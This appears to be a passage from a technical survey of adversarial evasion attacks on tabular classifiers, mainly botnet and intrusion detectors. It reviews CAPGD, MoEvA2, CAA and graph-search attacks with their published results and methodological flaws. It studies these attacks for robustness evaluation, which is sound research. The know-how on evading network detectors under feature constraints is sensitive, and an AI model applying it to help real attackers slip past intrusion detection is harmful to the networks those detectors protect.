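Simonetto and colleagues tested CAPGD in 2024 on five neural network architectures designed for tabular data. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, RLN learns how strongly to limit each of its weights, STG learns which features to use, and VIME first trains on unlabelled data. They set the $L_2$ budget to 0.5 for every dataset. They attacked only the class an attacker would want to disguise, so robust accuracy on CTU-13 is the share of botnet rows that the model still detects.

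The table gives the range across the five models. It includes phishing websites and intensive-care patients as well as the loan data.

| Data | Relations | Before the attack | C-PGD | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 14 | 92.5–94.4% | 88.5–93.3% | 10.9–72.6% |
| Loans | 10 | 66.4–69.5% | 66.4–69.5% | 0.2–55.5% |
| Patients | 30 | 72.3–79.7% | 71.5–77.5% | 10.2–65.1% |
| CTU-13 | 360 | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% |

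CAPGD is clearly a much stronger attack on the first three datasets. However, the comparison may underrate C-PGD. Its published schedule sets the step size at iteration $k$ of $K$ to

$$\eta^k = \epsilon \times 10^{-(1 + \lfloor k / \lfloor K/7 \rfloor \rfloor)}$$

With only 10 iterations, the steps are 10% of the budget, then 1%, then 0.1%, and so on. If the attack scales each gradient to length 1, as is usual for $L_2$ attacks, the row can move at most about 11% of the budget in total. In 2021, C-PGD ran for 1,000 iterations and took 142 steps of 10% before the first reduction. The shorter run could help explain why C-PGD no longer fooled any of the loan models, although the models also differ between the two studies.

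The researchers also removed parts of CAPGD one at a time. These are the robust accuracies for TabNet:

| Data | Full CAPGD | No repair | No start from the original | No random start | No adaptive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 19.3% | 19.2% | 27.6% | 29.7% | 34.4% |
| Loans | 6.3% | 30.4% | 33.1% | 10.8% | 7.3% |
| Patients | 10.2% | 10.1% | 20.7% | 17.5% | 42.3% |
| CTU-13 | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

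Repair made a difference only on the loan data, and the adaptive step mattered most on the phishing and patient data. The study did not test a version without momentum, so it is unknown how much momentum contributes.

When CAPGD fails, an attack that ignores the constraints cannot replace it as a measure of robustness. Among normally trained models, *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the constraints and robustness to attacks that satisfy them.

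Later studies use CAPGD, though not always with its constraints. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses it to test large pre-trained models for tabular data. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses CAPGD's momentum and adaptive steps but treats every feature as mutable and enforces no relations between features, so its success rates don't measure how often valid inputs evade the model.

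### What stops CAPGD on CTU-13

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues divided the 360 relations into four groups to investigate the failure. Two groups contain one equation each, one for sent packets and the other for received packets. Each equation links 90 features by requiring two sums for the same packet total to be equal. The third group limits packets to 1,500 bytes, and the fourth keeps the minimum, maximum and sum in order for each port and direction.

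The table shows CAPGD's results when it had to satisfy only the relations listed. Figures for subsets of the last group are averages over five random selections.

| Relations enforced | Number | RLN | STG | TabNet | TabTransformer | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 360 | 97.8% | 95.3% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| Sent-packet equation | 1 | 97.8% | 95.3% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| Received-packet equation | 1 | 97.8% | 95.3% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
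| Packet-size limits | 34 | 75.3% | 95.3% | 31.4% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Orderings | 324 | 97.2% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| Half of the orderings | 162 | 94.9% | 95.3% | 84.5% | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| A quarter of the orderings | 81 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 59.9% | 95.3% | 37.8% |
| A tenth of the orderings | about 32 | 85.2% | 95.3% | 43.0% | 95.1% | 11.3% |

A single equation stops the attack on all five models, so conflict among hundreds of penalties can't be the whole explanation. The likely problem is that an equation must hold exactly. The 2024 paper states that optimisation alone does not make two values exactly equal, which is why CAPGD has a repair step. But the repair works only on equations with a single feature on the left. Both CTU-13 equations have sums on both sides, and the other 358 relations are inequalities, so the repair as published enforces none of the relations in this dataset.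 Rewriting each equation with one mutable feature on the left would test this explanation, provided the repaired value stayed within its allowed range.

The 324 orderings also stop almost every evasion on their own, without the equations. Here the number of constraints clearly matters, because TabNet's robust accuracy rises from 43.0% with a tenth of the orderings to 95.3% with all of them. Conflicting gradients could cause this rise, but so could the fact that each extra rule gives the row another chance to fail. The study doesn't report the angles between the gradients or how many rules each final row breaks, either of which would help separate the two explanations.

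Ties between features may make the orderings especially easy to break. If a port has only one connection, of 500 bytes, its minimum, maximum and sum are all 500. Raising the maximum alone makes it larger than the sum. The same problem occurs for an unused port, where all three are zero. Many ports in a short time window probably have one connection or none, but the researchers didn't test whether ties explain the failures.

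They also removed each group in turn and enforced the rest, but this never helped CAPGD. Every run still enforced at least one of the two equations, and either one is enough to stop the attack, so these runs provide little evidence about the other groups. A more informative test would remove both equations together.

CAPGD's success also depends on the model. It evaded VIME on every row when it had to satisfy only the packet-size limits, but it never evaded STG under any set of relations in the table. STG may have learned to rely on features that the attacker can't change, or its gradients may give the attack little useful direction. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

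Fixed features are a weaker explanation for the failure as a whole. Neither study measured the effect of making more features mutable, but FENCE found valid evasions of a different network while changing only mutable features. Fixed features therefore don't rule out valid evasion in this data, though they may still make a general gradient search harder.

Chernikova and Oprea let the attacker change only sent traffic. If the 2024 study did the same, every feature in the received-packet equation should be fixed, and the attack shouldn't be able to violate it. Perhaps the two studies define the mutable features differently, or rounding errors violate the equation when the software rescales a row.

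Scaling could also be part of the problem, because the published objective adds the penalties without weighting them. A few large penalties could overwhelm the detector's gradient, while very small ones might have no effect. Neither paper varies the weights in its experiments.

### Adjusting the weight of each constraint

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, replace the fixed sum of penalties with weights that change during the attack. They write each constraint as $g_j(x) \le b_j$ and give it a multiplier $\lambda_j$ and a penalty strength $\rho_j$. After each step, the attack updates the multiplier:

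$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \lambda_j + \rho_j \max\big(g_j(x+\delta) - b_j,\; -\lambda_j/\rho_j\big)$$

If a row exceeds a limit by 0.01 for 100 steps and $\rho_j$ stays at 1, the multiplier rises by 1. Once the row is inside the limit, the multiplier falls, but never below zero. The attack also increases $\rho_j$ at intervals, up to a maximum. In the two-feature example, a multiplier could in principle settle near 0.4, the value at which $b$ and $s$ rise together.

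The method, known as an augmented Lagrangian, also minimises the $L_2$ size of the change. On an intrusion detection dataset with 76 features, it had a valid success rate of 83.8% within a budget of 0.4, compared with 2.2% for PGD. On loan data, the rates were 45.2% and 0%.

These results suggest that gradient attacks can satisfy relations among network features when the weights adapt. They don't settle the question for CTU-13, because Nishad and colleagues didn't test that dataset, C-PGD or CAPGD. In a related attack that applies one change to many rows, they started from normal traffic and tried to make the detector flag it. If they did the same when altering rows individually, the 83.8% measures how often the attack can cause false alarms, not how often malicious traffic can evade detection.

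## Evolutionary search with three objectives: MoEvA2 and the combined attack CAA

MoEvA2 (Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack) is the evolutionary search that succeeded on CTU-13 where C-PGD failed. Simonetto and colleagues introduced both attacks in 2021. MoEvA2 breeds altered rows over many generations without using gradients. In 2024, the researchers combined it with CAPGD to form the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which later benchmarks have adopted.

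### Three separate objectives

MoEvA2 works on one original row $x$ at a time. It maintains a population of candidate rows and tries to minimise three quantities for each candidate $x'$:

$$g_1 = h(x'), \qquad g_2 = \|x'-x\|_p, \qquad g_3 = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \text{penalty}(x', \omega)$$

Here $h(x')$ is the detector's malicious score, $g_2$ is the distance from the original row, and $g_3$ is the total penalty for broken constraints, calculated as in C-PGD. The attack succeeds when one candidate has a score below the detection threshold, a distance within the budget and a penalty of zero.

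C-PGD adds evasion and validity together, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. MoEvA2 keeps its three objectives separate. It also needs only the detector's score, not its gradient, so it can attack random forests as well as neural networks.

### How a population evolves

The search has five steps:

1. Fill the population with copies of the original row.
2. Select parents from the population.
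3. Cross pairs of parents: cut both rows at the same two points and exchange the columns between the cuts.
4. Mutate the resulting children by changing some of their mutable features at random. Mutation leaves fixed features alone and keeps every value within its range.
5. Add the children to the population, evaluate every row on the three objectives, and choose which rows survive.

Steps 2 to 5 make up one generation, and the attack repeats them a set number of times. (The paper describes step 2 in two ways. In the main text, parents win a comparison between two candidates, but in the appendix the attack picks them at random.)

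Crossover does nothing at first, because all the rows are identical. Mutation creates the first differences, and crossover can then combine changes that arose in separate rows. Simonetto and colleagues say that crossover helps to preserve the constraints because children keep their parents' values. This is always true of ranges and types, but for relations it depends on where the cuts fall. Suppose traffic on each port must average at most 1,500 bytes per packet:

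| Row | Port 80 packets | Port 80 bytes | Port 443 packets | Port 443 bytes | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 4 | 6,000 | 10 | 2,000 | yes |
| Parent 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 20 | 24,000 | yes |
| Port 80 from parent 1, port 443 from parent 2 | 4 | 6,000 | 20 | 24,000 | yes |
| Middle columns from parent 1, outer columns from parent 2 | 2 | 6,000 | 10 | 24,000 | no |

The valid child inherits each port's columns together. The invalid child has 3,000 bytes per packet on port 80 and 2,400 on port 443, so its penalty is 1,500 + 900 = 2,400. Putting related columns next to each other should therefore make crossover more useful, although the paper doesn't test this.

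### Pareto dominance

To choose the survivors, MoEvA2 has to compare rows that are good in different ways. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5, the distance budget is 4, and there are four candidates:

| Candidate | Malicious score | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
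| B | 0.20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| C | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0 |
| D | 0.70 | 1.2 | 10 |

C dominates D because it has a lower score, a shorter distance and a smaller penalty. No row dominates A, B or C, so these three form the first Pareto front. The attack fills the next generation one front at a time, so it would drop D if there were room for only three rows. If a front has more rows than there are places left, the attack selects a varied subset of them.

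None of these candidates is a valid adversarial example yet. B evades the detector but breaks constraints, while C satisfies the constraints but the detector still flags it. Keeping both helps the search because a later change might repair B or lower C's score enough to evade the detector.

A weighted sum would favour one of them, depending on the weight given to the penalty. If each unit of penalty adds 0.01 to the score, B has the lowest total, 0.50, compared with 0.60 for C. If each unit adds 0.1, B's total rises to 3.2 and C has the lowest. Pareto dominance needs no such weight because it compares penalties only with other penalties.

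### Why the search starts from copies

In preliminary experiments, Simonetto and colleagues found that starting from copies of the original row worked better than starting from random rows. A copy starts with a distance and a penalty of zero, so the search only has to lower the score while keeping the row valid. A random row would probably break many of CTU-13's 360 relations, which the search would then have to repair.

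No altered row can dominate an unaltered copy, because any change makes the distance greater than zero. The copy therefore always belongs to the first front. It can remain in the population as a valid starting point for new mutations, unless the front grows too large to keep every row.

### Results on CTU-13 in 2021

MoEvA2 had the same 389 botnet rows and the same $L_2$ budget of 4 as C-PGD, and ran for 1,000 generations.

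| Detector | Valid | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest | 100% | 7.62% | 5.41% |

The result for the neural network shows that valid adversarial examples existed for every row within the same budget, but C-PGD found none of them. Its success rate of zero was therefore due to the weakness of the attack and is not evidence that the detector was robust.

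The random forest was much harder to fool. MoEvA2 found valid rows every time but rarely found one that the forest misclassified, so the constraints were not the main reason. A forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, and a tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of its thresholds. Many small mutations therefore leave the score unchanged, which gives the search little to guide it. The forest may also actually be more robust, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

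Even the 5.41% may be too high. All the percentages published for the forest on CTU-13 match whole numbers of rows out of 407, the number of botnet rows in the test set, and none match whole numbers out of 389. Out of 407, 5.41% is 22 rows on which the attack succeeded. If the forest had already missed the 18 rows outside the 389 before the attack, they could account for most of those 22.

The researchers then retrained both detectors on MoEvA2 examples generated from training rows with a budget of 1, and attacked them again with the original budget of 4. The success rate against the neural network fell from 100% to 0.80%, while the rate against the forest only fell from 5.41% to 4.67%. Adding the binary features that had stopped C-PGD on the loan data reduced success against the network to zero, but success against the forest rose slightly, to 6.63%.

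Some of this protection could come from slowing the search down. On the loan data, MoEvA2 reached an 84% success rate after 12 generations against the original network but needed 100 against the defended ones. The number of generations also made a large difference on CTU-13, even without a defence:

| Generations | Success against the undefended network |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12.92% |
| 500 | 99.48% |
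| 1,000 | 100% |

In a trial run with 100 generations, the malicious score was falling slowly but had not reached the threshold when the search ended.

### CAA: the fast attack first

On other datasets, CAPGD often succeeds in a few seconds where MoEvA2 takes a minute or more. CAA uses the slower attack only when it has to:

1. Set aside the rows that the detector already misclassifies.
2. Run CAPGD on the others, and check whether each result is valid, misclassified and within budget.
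3. Run MoEvA2 on the rows for which CAPGD failed, and check its results in the same way.

CAPGD and MoEvA2 also succeed on different rows. Simonetto and colleagues compared them in 2024 on all four datasets and five architectures, together with a graph search called BF\*. Only CAPGD succeeded on 477 of the original rows, and only MoEvA2 succeeded on 953. Against RLN on the loan data, CAA found slightly more examples than MoEvA2 alone and took 10 seconds instead of 50.

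CAA has no such advantage on CTU-13, because CAPGD fails on every row. The table shows robust accuracy and running times with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. For each original row, MoEvA2 ran for 100 generations and created 100 new rows in each, for a total of 10,000.

| Model | Before the attack | CAA | Seconds for MoEvA2 alone | Seconds for CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 96.1% | 0.0% | 157 | 182 |
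| VIME | 95.1% | 40.8% | 107 | 116 |
| RLN | 97.8% | 94.0% | 98 | 112 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 98 | 110 |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 105 | 119 |

Running CAPGD first only adds time here. The paper puts the extra time at under 14%, but the figures for TabNet imply 16%.

The architectures seem to differ greatly in how well they withstand the attack. TabNet no longer detected any of the botnet rows, while TabTransformer and STG still detected every row they had detected before. All five models had detected at least 95% of the botnet rows before the attack, so their accuracy on unmodified traffic didn't predict these differences.

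CAA also attacked two types of tree-based detector, using only its search stage. Robust accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.2% for a random forest and from 97.3% to 76.3% for XGBoost. Adversarial examples made for the neural networks lowered accuracy to no lower than 95.0% for the random forest and 97.1% for XGBoost. Testing with only those examples would have made XGBoost look almost completely robust.

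### Which relations slow the search

The tests that enforced only some of CTU-13's relations help to explain the differences. Either packet equation was enough to stop CAPGD, but CAA can often satisfy one:

| Relations enforced | RLN | STG | TabNet | TabTransformer | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 360 | 94.0% | 95.3% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 40.8% |
| All except the sent-packet equation | 93.9% | 95.3% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 21.0% |
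| All except the received-packet equation | 94.1% | 95.3% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 37.1% |
| All except the packet-size limits | 93.9% | 95.3% | 0.1% | 95.3% | 40.8% |
| All except the orderings | 89.3% | 95.3% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 2.4% |
| Only the sent-packet equation | 91.6% | 95.3% | 0.0% | 95.2% | 2.8% |
| Only the packet-size limits | 72.0% | 95.3% | 0.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Only the orderings | 92.7% | 95.3% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 19.0% |

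With only the sent-packet equation enforced, CAA fooled VIME on almost every row. A MoEvA2 mutation keeps the equation exact if it happens to leave all 90 linked features unchanged, whereas a gradient step tends to change many features at once. This supports the earlier explanation that CAPGD fails because it can't make two sums exactly equal.

For VIME, removing the 324 ordering constraints on minimum, maximum and sum lowered robust accuracy from 40.8% to 2.4%, a much larger drop than removing any other group of constraints caused.

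STG's results are different, because the attack never fooled it under any set of relations, even when only the 34 packet-size limits applied. The relations therefore can't be the only thing protecting this model. A simple test of whether STG mostly ignores the mutable features would be to alter them at random and record how much the score changes.

### More distance or more generations

Simonetto and colleagues also varied CAA's budgets one at a time. First they changed the allowed $L_2$ distance and kept the search at 100 generations:

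| Model | Distance 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 56.1% | 40.8% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| RLN | 95.2% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 86.5% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Raising the distance limit above 1.0 helped the attack only against TabTransformer. The results for VIME and RLN didn't change, even with a limit five times larger. The search starts at the original row and also tries to keep the distance small, so it probably never came near the larger limit in 100 generations.

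Next, they kept the distance at 0.5 and changed the number of generations:

| Model | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 76.0% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| RLN | 95.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

RLN at first appeared robust but then proved completely vulnerable, although the model, the constraints and the distance were unchanged. Increasing CAPGD's iterations to as many as 100 had no effect on any of the five models.

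The 2021 study found that 100 generations were too few for CTU-13, so it used 1,000. The main comparison in 2024 still used 100 for every dataset, which is why its figure for RLN is 94.0%. If running time grows in proportion to the number of generations, 1,000 generations against RLN would take only about 16 minutes.

A model may therefore withstand the attack only because the search was too short. Stopping as soon as the results level off is also unsafe. RLN's robust accuracy fell by less than two percentage points between 50 and 100 generations, which could easily be mistaken for a plateau, and then by 70 points between 100 and 200.

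The same doubt applies to TabTransformer. It kept 95.1% accuracy after 1,000 generations at a distance of 0.5, and 86.5% after 100 generations at a distance of 5.0. The study didn't combine the longer search with the larger distance, which could lower accuracy much further. The evidence for STG's robustness is stronger, since neither change had any effect, but a failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial examples exist.

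### When a longer search loses examples

On the loan data, running MoEvA2 for longer sometimes made the attack less effective. TabTransformer's robust accuracy rose from 7.9% after 100 generations to 10.5% after 1,000. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to how the attack selects rows for the next generation. When every row in the population is on the Pareto front, the attack still has to discard some, and it may discard a valid adversarial example while keeping a row that only adds variety.

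They tested this explanation with a population ten times larger. The search took longer to find its first adversarial examples and ran 3.4 times as long, but its success rate never fell between generations. Saving each valid example as soon as it appears would prevent the same loss with less computation, because later generations could not erase it.

A model's measured robustness can also rise when the distance budget grows. On the loan data, STG's robust accuracy rose from 38.5% at a distance of 1.0 to 48.9% at 5.0. Its true robustness can't have increased, since every row within the smaller budget is also within the larger one, so the attack must have missed examples that it had found before. According to the paper, conflicts between the features' ranges and the relations can produce invalid rows when the budget is large.

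### Judging defences with CAA

The 2024 study also used CAA to test adversarial training with PGD examples. On CTU-13, VIME's robust accuracy rose from 40.8% to 94.0% and RLN's from 94.0% to 97.1%, and both models detected about as many unaltered botnet rows as before. These tests used the same short search as the main comparison. The undefended RLN also scored 94.0% under that search, but a longer search reduced its accuracy to zero, so VIME's new score is weak evidence that the defence works.

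After the same training, TabNet detected only 0.2% of botnet rows, even without an attack. When the researchers added synthetic rows from a generative model to the training data, its robust accuracy reached 100%. However, robust accuracy on CTU-13 counts only botnet rows, so even a detector that flags all traffic as malicious would score 100%.

The leaderboard in *TabularBench* (2024), which uses CAA by default, shows how misleading this can be. The table compares two versions of STG on CTU-13, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training on synthetic rows. The last column is derived from the published recall and precision, assuming 407 botnet rows.

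| Training | Robust accuracy | Precision | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 98.2% | 7 |
| Adversarial, with synthetic rows | 98.3% | 1.3% | about 31,000 |

The second detector ranks highest by robust accuracy. But it catches only 12 more botnet rows than the first and raises about 31,000 false alarms among roughly 55,000 test rows, so no network operator would want it. A table of robust accuracies for intrusion detectors should therefore also list precision or the number of false alarms.

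### Evolutionary search on other traffic data

Not every evolutionary attack keeps its objectives separate. Tafreshian and Zhang (2025), in *A Defensive Framework Against Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, used a genetic algorithm on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. They describe its objective as multi-objective, but it combines evasion and distance in a single score:

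$$f(x') = P(\text{benign} \mid x') - \lambda \|x - x'\|$$

The choice of $\lambda$ can decide which candidate survives. Suppose one candidate has a benign probability of 0.8 at a distance of 2, and another has 0.4 at a distance of 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first wins with a score of 0.60 to 0.35. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the second wins with a score of 0.15 to −0.20, although a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag it. Pareto selection would keep both candidates.

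The score also has no penalty for broken constraints. Instead, when the algorithm changes one feature, it adjusts the allowed range of a correlated feature. For example, it changes the range for received bytes when it increases the bytes sent. This should make the altered rows look more typical, but it could exclude valid traffic because the correlations don't always hold. A computer that uploads a large file sends many bytes and receives few. The adjustment also doesn't ensure that exact relations between features hold.

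The fitness function uses an ensemble of four conventional models, including a random forest, and the search runs for up to 1,000 generations. Tafreshian and Zhang report that their combined defences, which include adversarial training, raised detection accuracy by 35% on average and reduced false positives by 12.5%. These figures measure the combined effect of the defences, not how often the genetic algorithm found a valid evasion.

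### Pretrained tabular models

Some newer tabular models need no training on the user's data. A tabular foundation model learns from a large collection of synthetic tables in advance. To classify a new row, it reads a set of labelled example rows, called the context, along with it. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* ran CAA on two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, in 2025. These are the robust accuracies on the phishing data, with two conventional models for comparison:

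| Model | Before the attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| TabICL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| STG | 93.3% | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| XGBoost | 97.4% | not applicable | 16.3% |

TabICL looked the most robust of these models under CAPGD, but its robust accuracy was only 20.2% once the evolutionary search ran as well. A gradient attack alone would have given the wrong ranking. Increasing the search from 50 to 200 generations more than halved the robust accuracy of both pretrained models on this dataset.

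The study has no results for network traffic. Both models accepted at most 500 features, and CTU-13 has 756, so the researchers left it out.

In November 2026, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tested a newer version, TabPFN-2.5, along with TabICL and XGBoost, on CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, a dataset of botnet traffic from internet-connected devices. The researchers ran a simplified gradient attack on a surrogate for each detector, then tried the altered rows on the detector itself. In most settings, these rows fooled the detectors more often than rows with random changes of the same maximum size, so the optimised changes exploited something specific about the models.

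The attack had no evolutionary stage. It also enforced no relations among features, so the number of valid evasions is unknown. On CIC-IDS2017, the researchers had removed seven packet-length features because each one alone could separate benign from malicious traffic with over 97% accuracy. These included the standard deviation and variance of packet length, so even an attack that enforced relations would not have had to keep those two consistent.

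TabPFN-2.5 accepts larger tables with more features than TabPFNv2, so the size limit that excluded CTU-13 in 2025 may no longer prevent a test with all 360 relations and a search of 1,000 generations.

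## Searching discrete changes without gradients: graph search and perturbation patterns

MoEvA2 found a valid evasion of a random forest for only about 5% of botnet rows. Decision trees are difficult to attack because their output changes in steps, and categorical features are difficult for a similar reason, since there is no value between TCP and UDP. Two other methods work directly with discrete changes. Graph search looks for the sequence of allowed changes that takes the least effort, and can sometimes prove that no other sequence takes less. The Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method (A2PM) makes random changes based on values already seen in each class of traffic.

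### Why trees and categories give no useful gradient

A decision tree classifies a row by testing its features against thresholds, such as whether the flow has at least 13 packets. The invented flow has 10, and raising the count to 11 or 12 doesn't change the output, but raising it to 13 does. The gradient is zero between thresholds and doesn't exist at them. The outputs of random forests and XGBoost have more and smaller steps, but are still flat between them.

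Estimating the gradient from outputs doesn't solve this. ZOO does so by changing a feature by a tiny amount and measuring the effect, but a change that small usually doesn't alter a tree's output. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* compares ZOO with two other black-box attacks, HopSkipJump and Square Attack. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted labels to locate the decision boundary. Square Attack makes larger random changes and keeps those that raise the detector's loss. The table gives XGBoost's accuracy, averaged over $L_\infty$ budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations.

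| Traffic data | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 97.4% | 88.6% | 80.6% | 29.9% |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 99.8% | 97.3% | 51.6% | 46.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.4% | 43.8% |

Testing with ZOO alone would make XGBoost look robust. ZOO didn't fail for lack of queries, since it made about 860 per row and budget on UNSW-NB15, compared with 150 for Square Attack. A random forest on the same data averaged 80.6% under ZOO and 18.4% under Square Attack.

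*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) also found an accurate but fragile forest, whose accuracy fell from 99.98% to 27% under FGSM with a budget of 0.01. FGSM needs a gradient, which a forest does not provide, so the altered rows presumably came from another model.

A neural network's gradient for a categorical feature gives the effect of a tiny change, such as raising the UDP column from 0 to 0.01, while actually switching from TCP to UDP sets the UDP column to 1 and the TCP column to 0. The full switch may have a different or even opposite effect, so an attack has to test it directly.

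*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* encodes the protocols, services and connection states in UNSW-NB15 as numbers and lets the attacks shift them by fractions. It also does not enforce relations among features. The low accuracies therefore show that tree models are sensitive to small changes, but they don't measure how many valid evasions exist.

### Rows as nodes and changes as edges

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) treats evasion as a graph search. Each node is a row, and each edge is a change that the attacker can make, with a cost. The detector's robustness for a given row is measured by the lowest total cost of a path from that row to any row that the detector labels benign.

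Nobody has to draw the whole graph in advance. The search algorithm, BF\*, keeps a list of rows that it has reached but not yet explored. It takes the row with the lowest score and stops if that row evades the detector. Otherwise, it adds the rows that are one change away and repeats. The score determines the type of search:

- Uniform-cost search uses the cost of reaching the row, $g$.
- Greedy best-first search uses an estimate of the remaining cost, $h$, called the heuristic.
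- A\* uses the sum, $g + h$.

Suppose a small decision tree labels a flow benign if it has at least 13 packets or lasts at least 3 seconds. The attacker starts from the invented flow of 10 packets, 6,000 bytes and 2 seconds. Adding a 60-byte packet costs 1, and lengthening the flow by a second costs 4. For a row that the detector still flags, the remaining cost is the smaller of 4 and the number of packets needed to reach 13. The table omits rows that combine both changes, which cost at least 5.

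| Row | Cost so far, $g$ | Remaining cost, $h$ | $g + h$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 packets, 2 seconds | 0 | 3 | 3 | malicious |
| 11 packets, 2 seconds | 1 | 2 | 3 | malicious |
| 12 packets, 2 seconds | 2 | 1 | 3 | malicious |
| 13 packets, 2 seconds | 3 | 0 | 3 | benign |
| 10 packets, 3 seconds | 4 | 0 | 4 | benign |

A\* adds packets one at a time and returns the row with 13 packets, at a cost of 3. Greedy best-first search ignores the cost so far, so it goes straight to the 3-second row, which has a cost of 4.

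The graph can also keep the features consistent if each move recalculates the dependent features. The final row then has 13 packets, 6,180 bytes and a mean packet size of 475.4 bytes, and its rates agree with its totals. If a move changes only the packet count, every row it produces is inconsistent, and even a perfect search will return an impossible flow.

### When A\* guarantees the cheapest evasion

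A\* returns the lowest-cost evasion if its heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. Doubling every estimate in the example raises the 11-packet row's score to 1 + 4 = 5 but leaves the 3-second row's score at 4, so A\* returns the higher-cost evasion. However, multiplying a valid heuristic by $\varepsilon$ gives an evasion whose cost is at most $\varepsilon$ times the minimum.

Kulynych and colleagues prove that a suitable heuristic exists when the cost of each edge is the distance between its two rows, measured by a norm such as $L_1$ or $L_2$. The heuristic is a lower bound on the straight-line distance to the detector's decision boundary. A path through allowed rows can't be shorter than a straight line that ignores the constraints. For a linear detector that scores a row as $w \cdot x + b$ and has its threshold at zero, the distance has an exact formula:

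$$h(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

Here $p$ is the order of the norm used for the edge costs. If the weights are 3 and 4 and the score is 10, the $L_2$ distance is 10 / 5 = 2, so no evasion can have a path cost below 2. The heuristic is zero for rows that already evade.

Neural networks need much slower methods to compute a lower bound. Kulynych and colleagues also tried a quick approximation that divides the score by the size of the gradient. It can overestimate, so the search is no longer guaranteed to find the lowest-cost evasion, although every evasion it found against one non-linear model did have the lowest cost. The approximation can't work on trees because their gradient is zero. The heuristic in the worked example used the thresholds of a single tree, and a forest of hundreds would need something closer to the exact solver described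 earlier for XGBoost.

The guarantee covers only the listed moves, costs and detector. An attacker with a move that the analyst left out may find a lower-cost evasion. The graph also includes only a limited set of values for each numeric feature, so it may miss a lower-cost evasion that falls between two of them. Within the graph, A\* can rule out evasions up to a certain cost by exploring every row up to that cost without finding one, which evolutionary search can't do.

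Kulynych and colleagues tested this on a linear detector of Twitter bots. They divided most features into 20 bins and started a search from each of the 41 test accounts the detector had flagged. On average, 2.2 changes were enough to evade it, and A\* explored up to 32 times fewer rows than uniform-cost search. They had removed three features, including the ratio of followers to friends, because they couldn't calculate how a change to an account would affect them. The test therefore didn't cover relations among features, which are the main difficulty in flow records.

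### How quickly the graph grows

Kulynych and colleagues argue that searching without a heuristic is impractical. In their example, each change raises or lowers one of two features by one. With 30 changes, they count up to $4^{30}$ nodes, which would take 36 years to explore at one nanosecond per node. But this figure counts sequences of changes, many of which lead to the same row. Only 1,861 different rows can be reached within 30 changes, so a search that skips rows it has already visited would finish almost immediately.

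The main problem is the number of features. FENCE could change 432 features in the CTU-13 botnet data. If each could only increase by one step, there would be 13.3 million ways to change three of them and 1.4 billion ways to change four. A good heuristic lets A\* skip most of these combinations, but with a weak one, A\* explores nearly as many as uniform-cost search.

Giving up some of the guarantee makes the search faster. On the Twitter data, multiplying the heuristic by 5 cut the running time by three orders of magnitude, and every evasion of the ordinary detection threshold still had the minimum cost. Hill climbing goes further by keeping only the best row at each step, so it can't return to an earlier row.

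Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, developed a greedy version of graph search that picks the change that most increases the detector's output per unit of cost. They tested it on Twitter bots, card fraud and home loans, against models that included XGBoost. Keeping 10 or 100 candidates instead of one didn't improve the success rate. The median evasion cost no more than the minimum, but the average was 1.8 times the minimum, and a few evasions cost over 100 times as much. They also avoided features that depend on one another.

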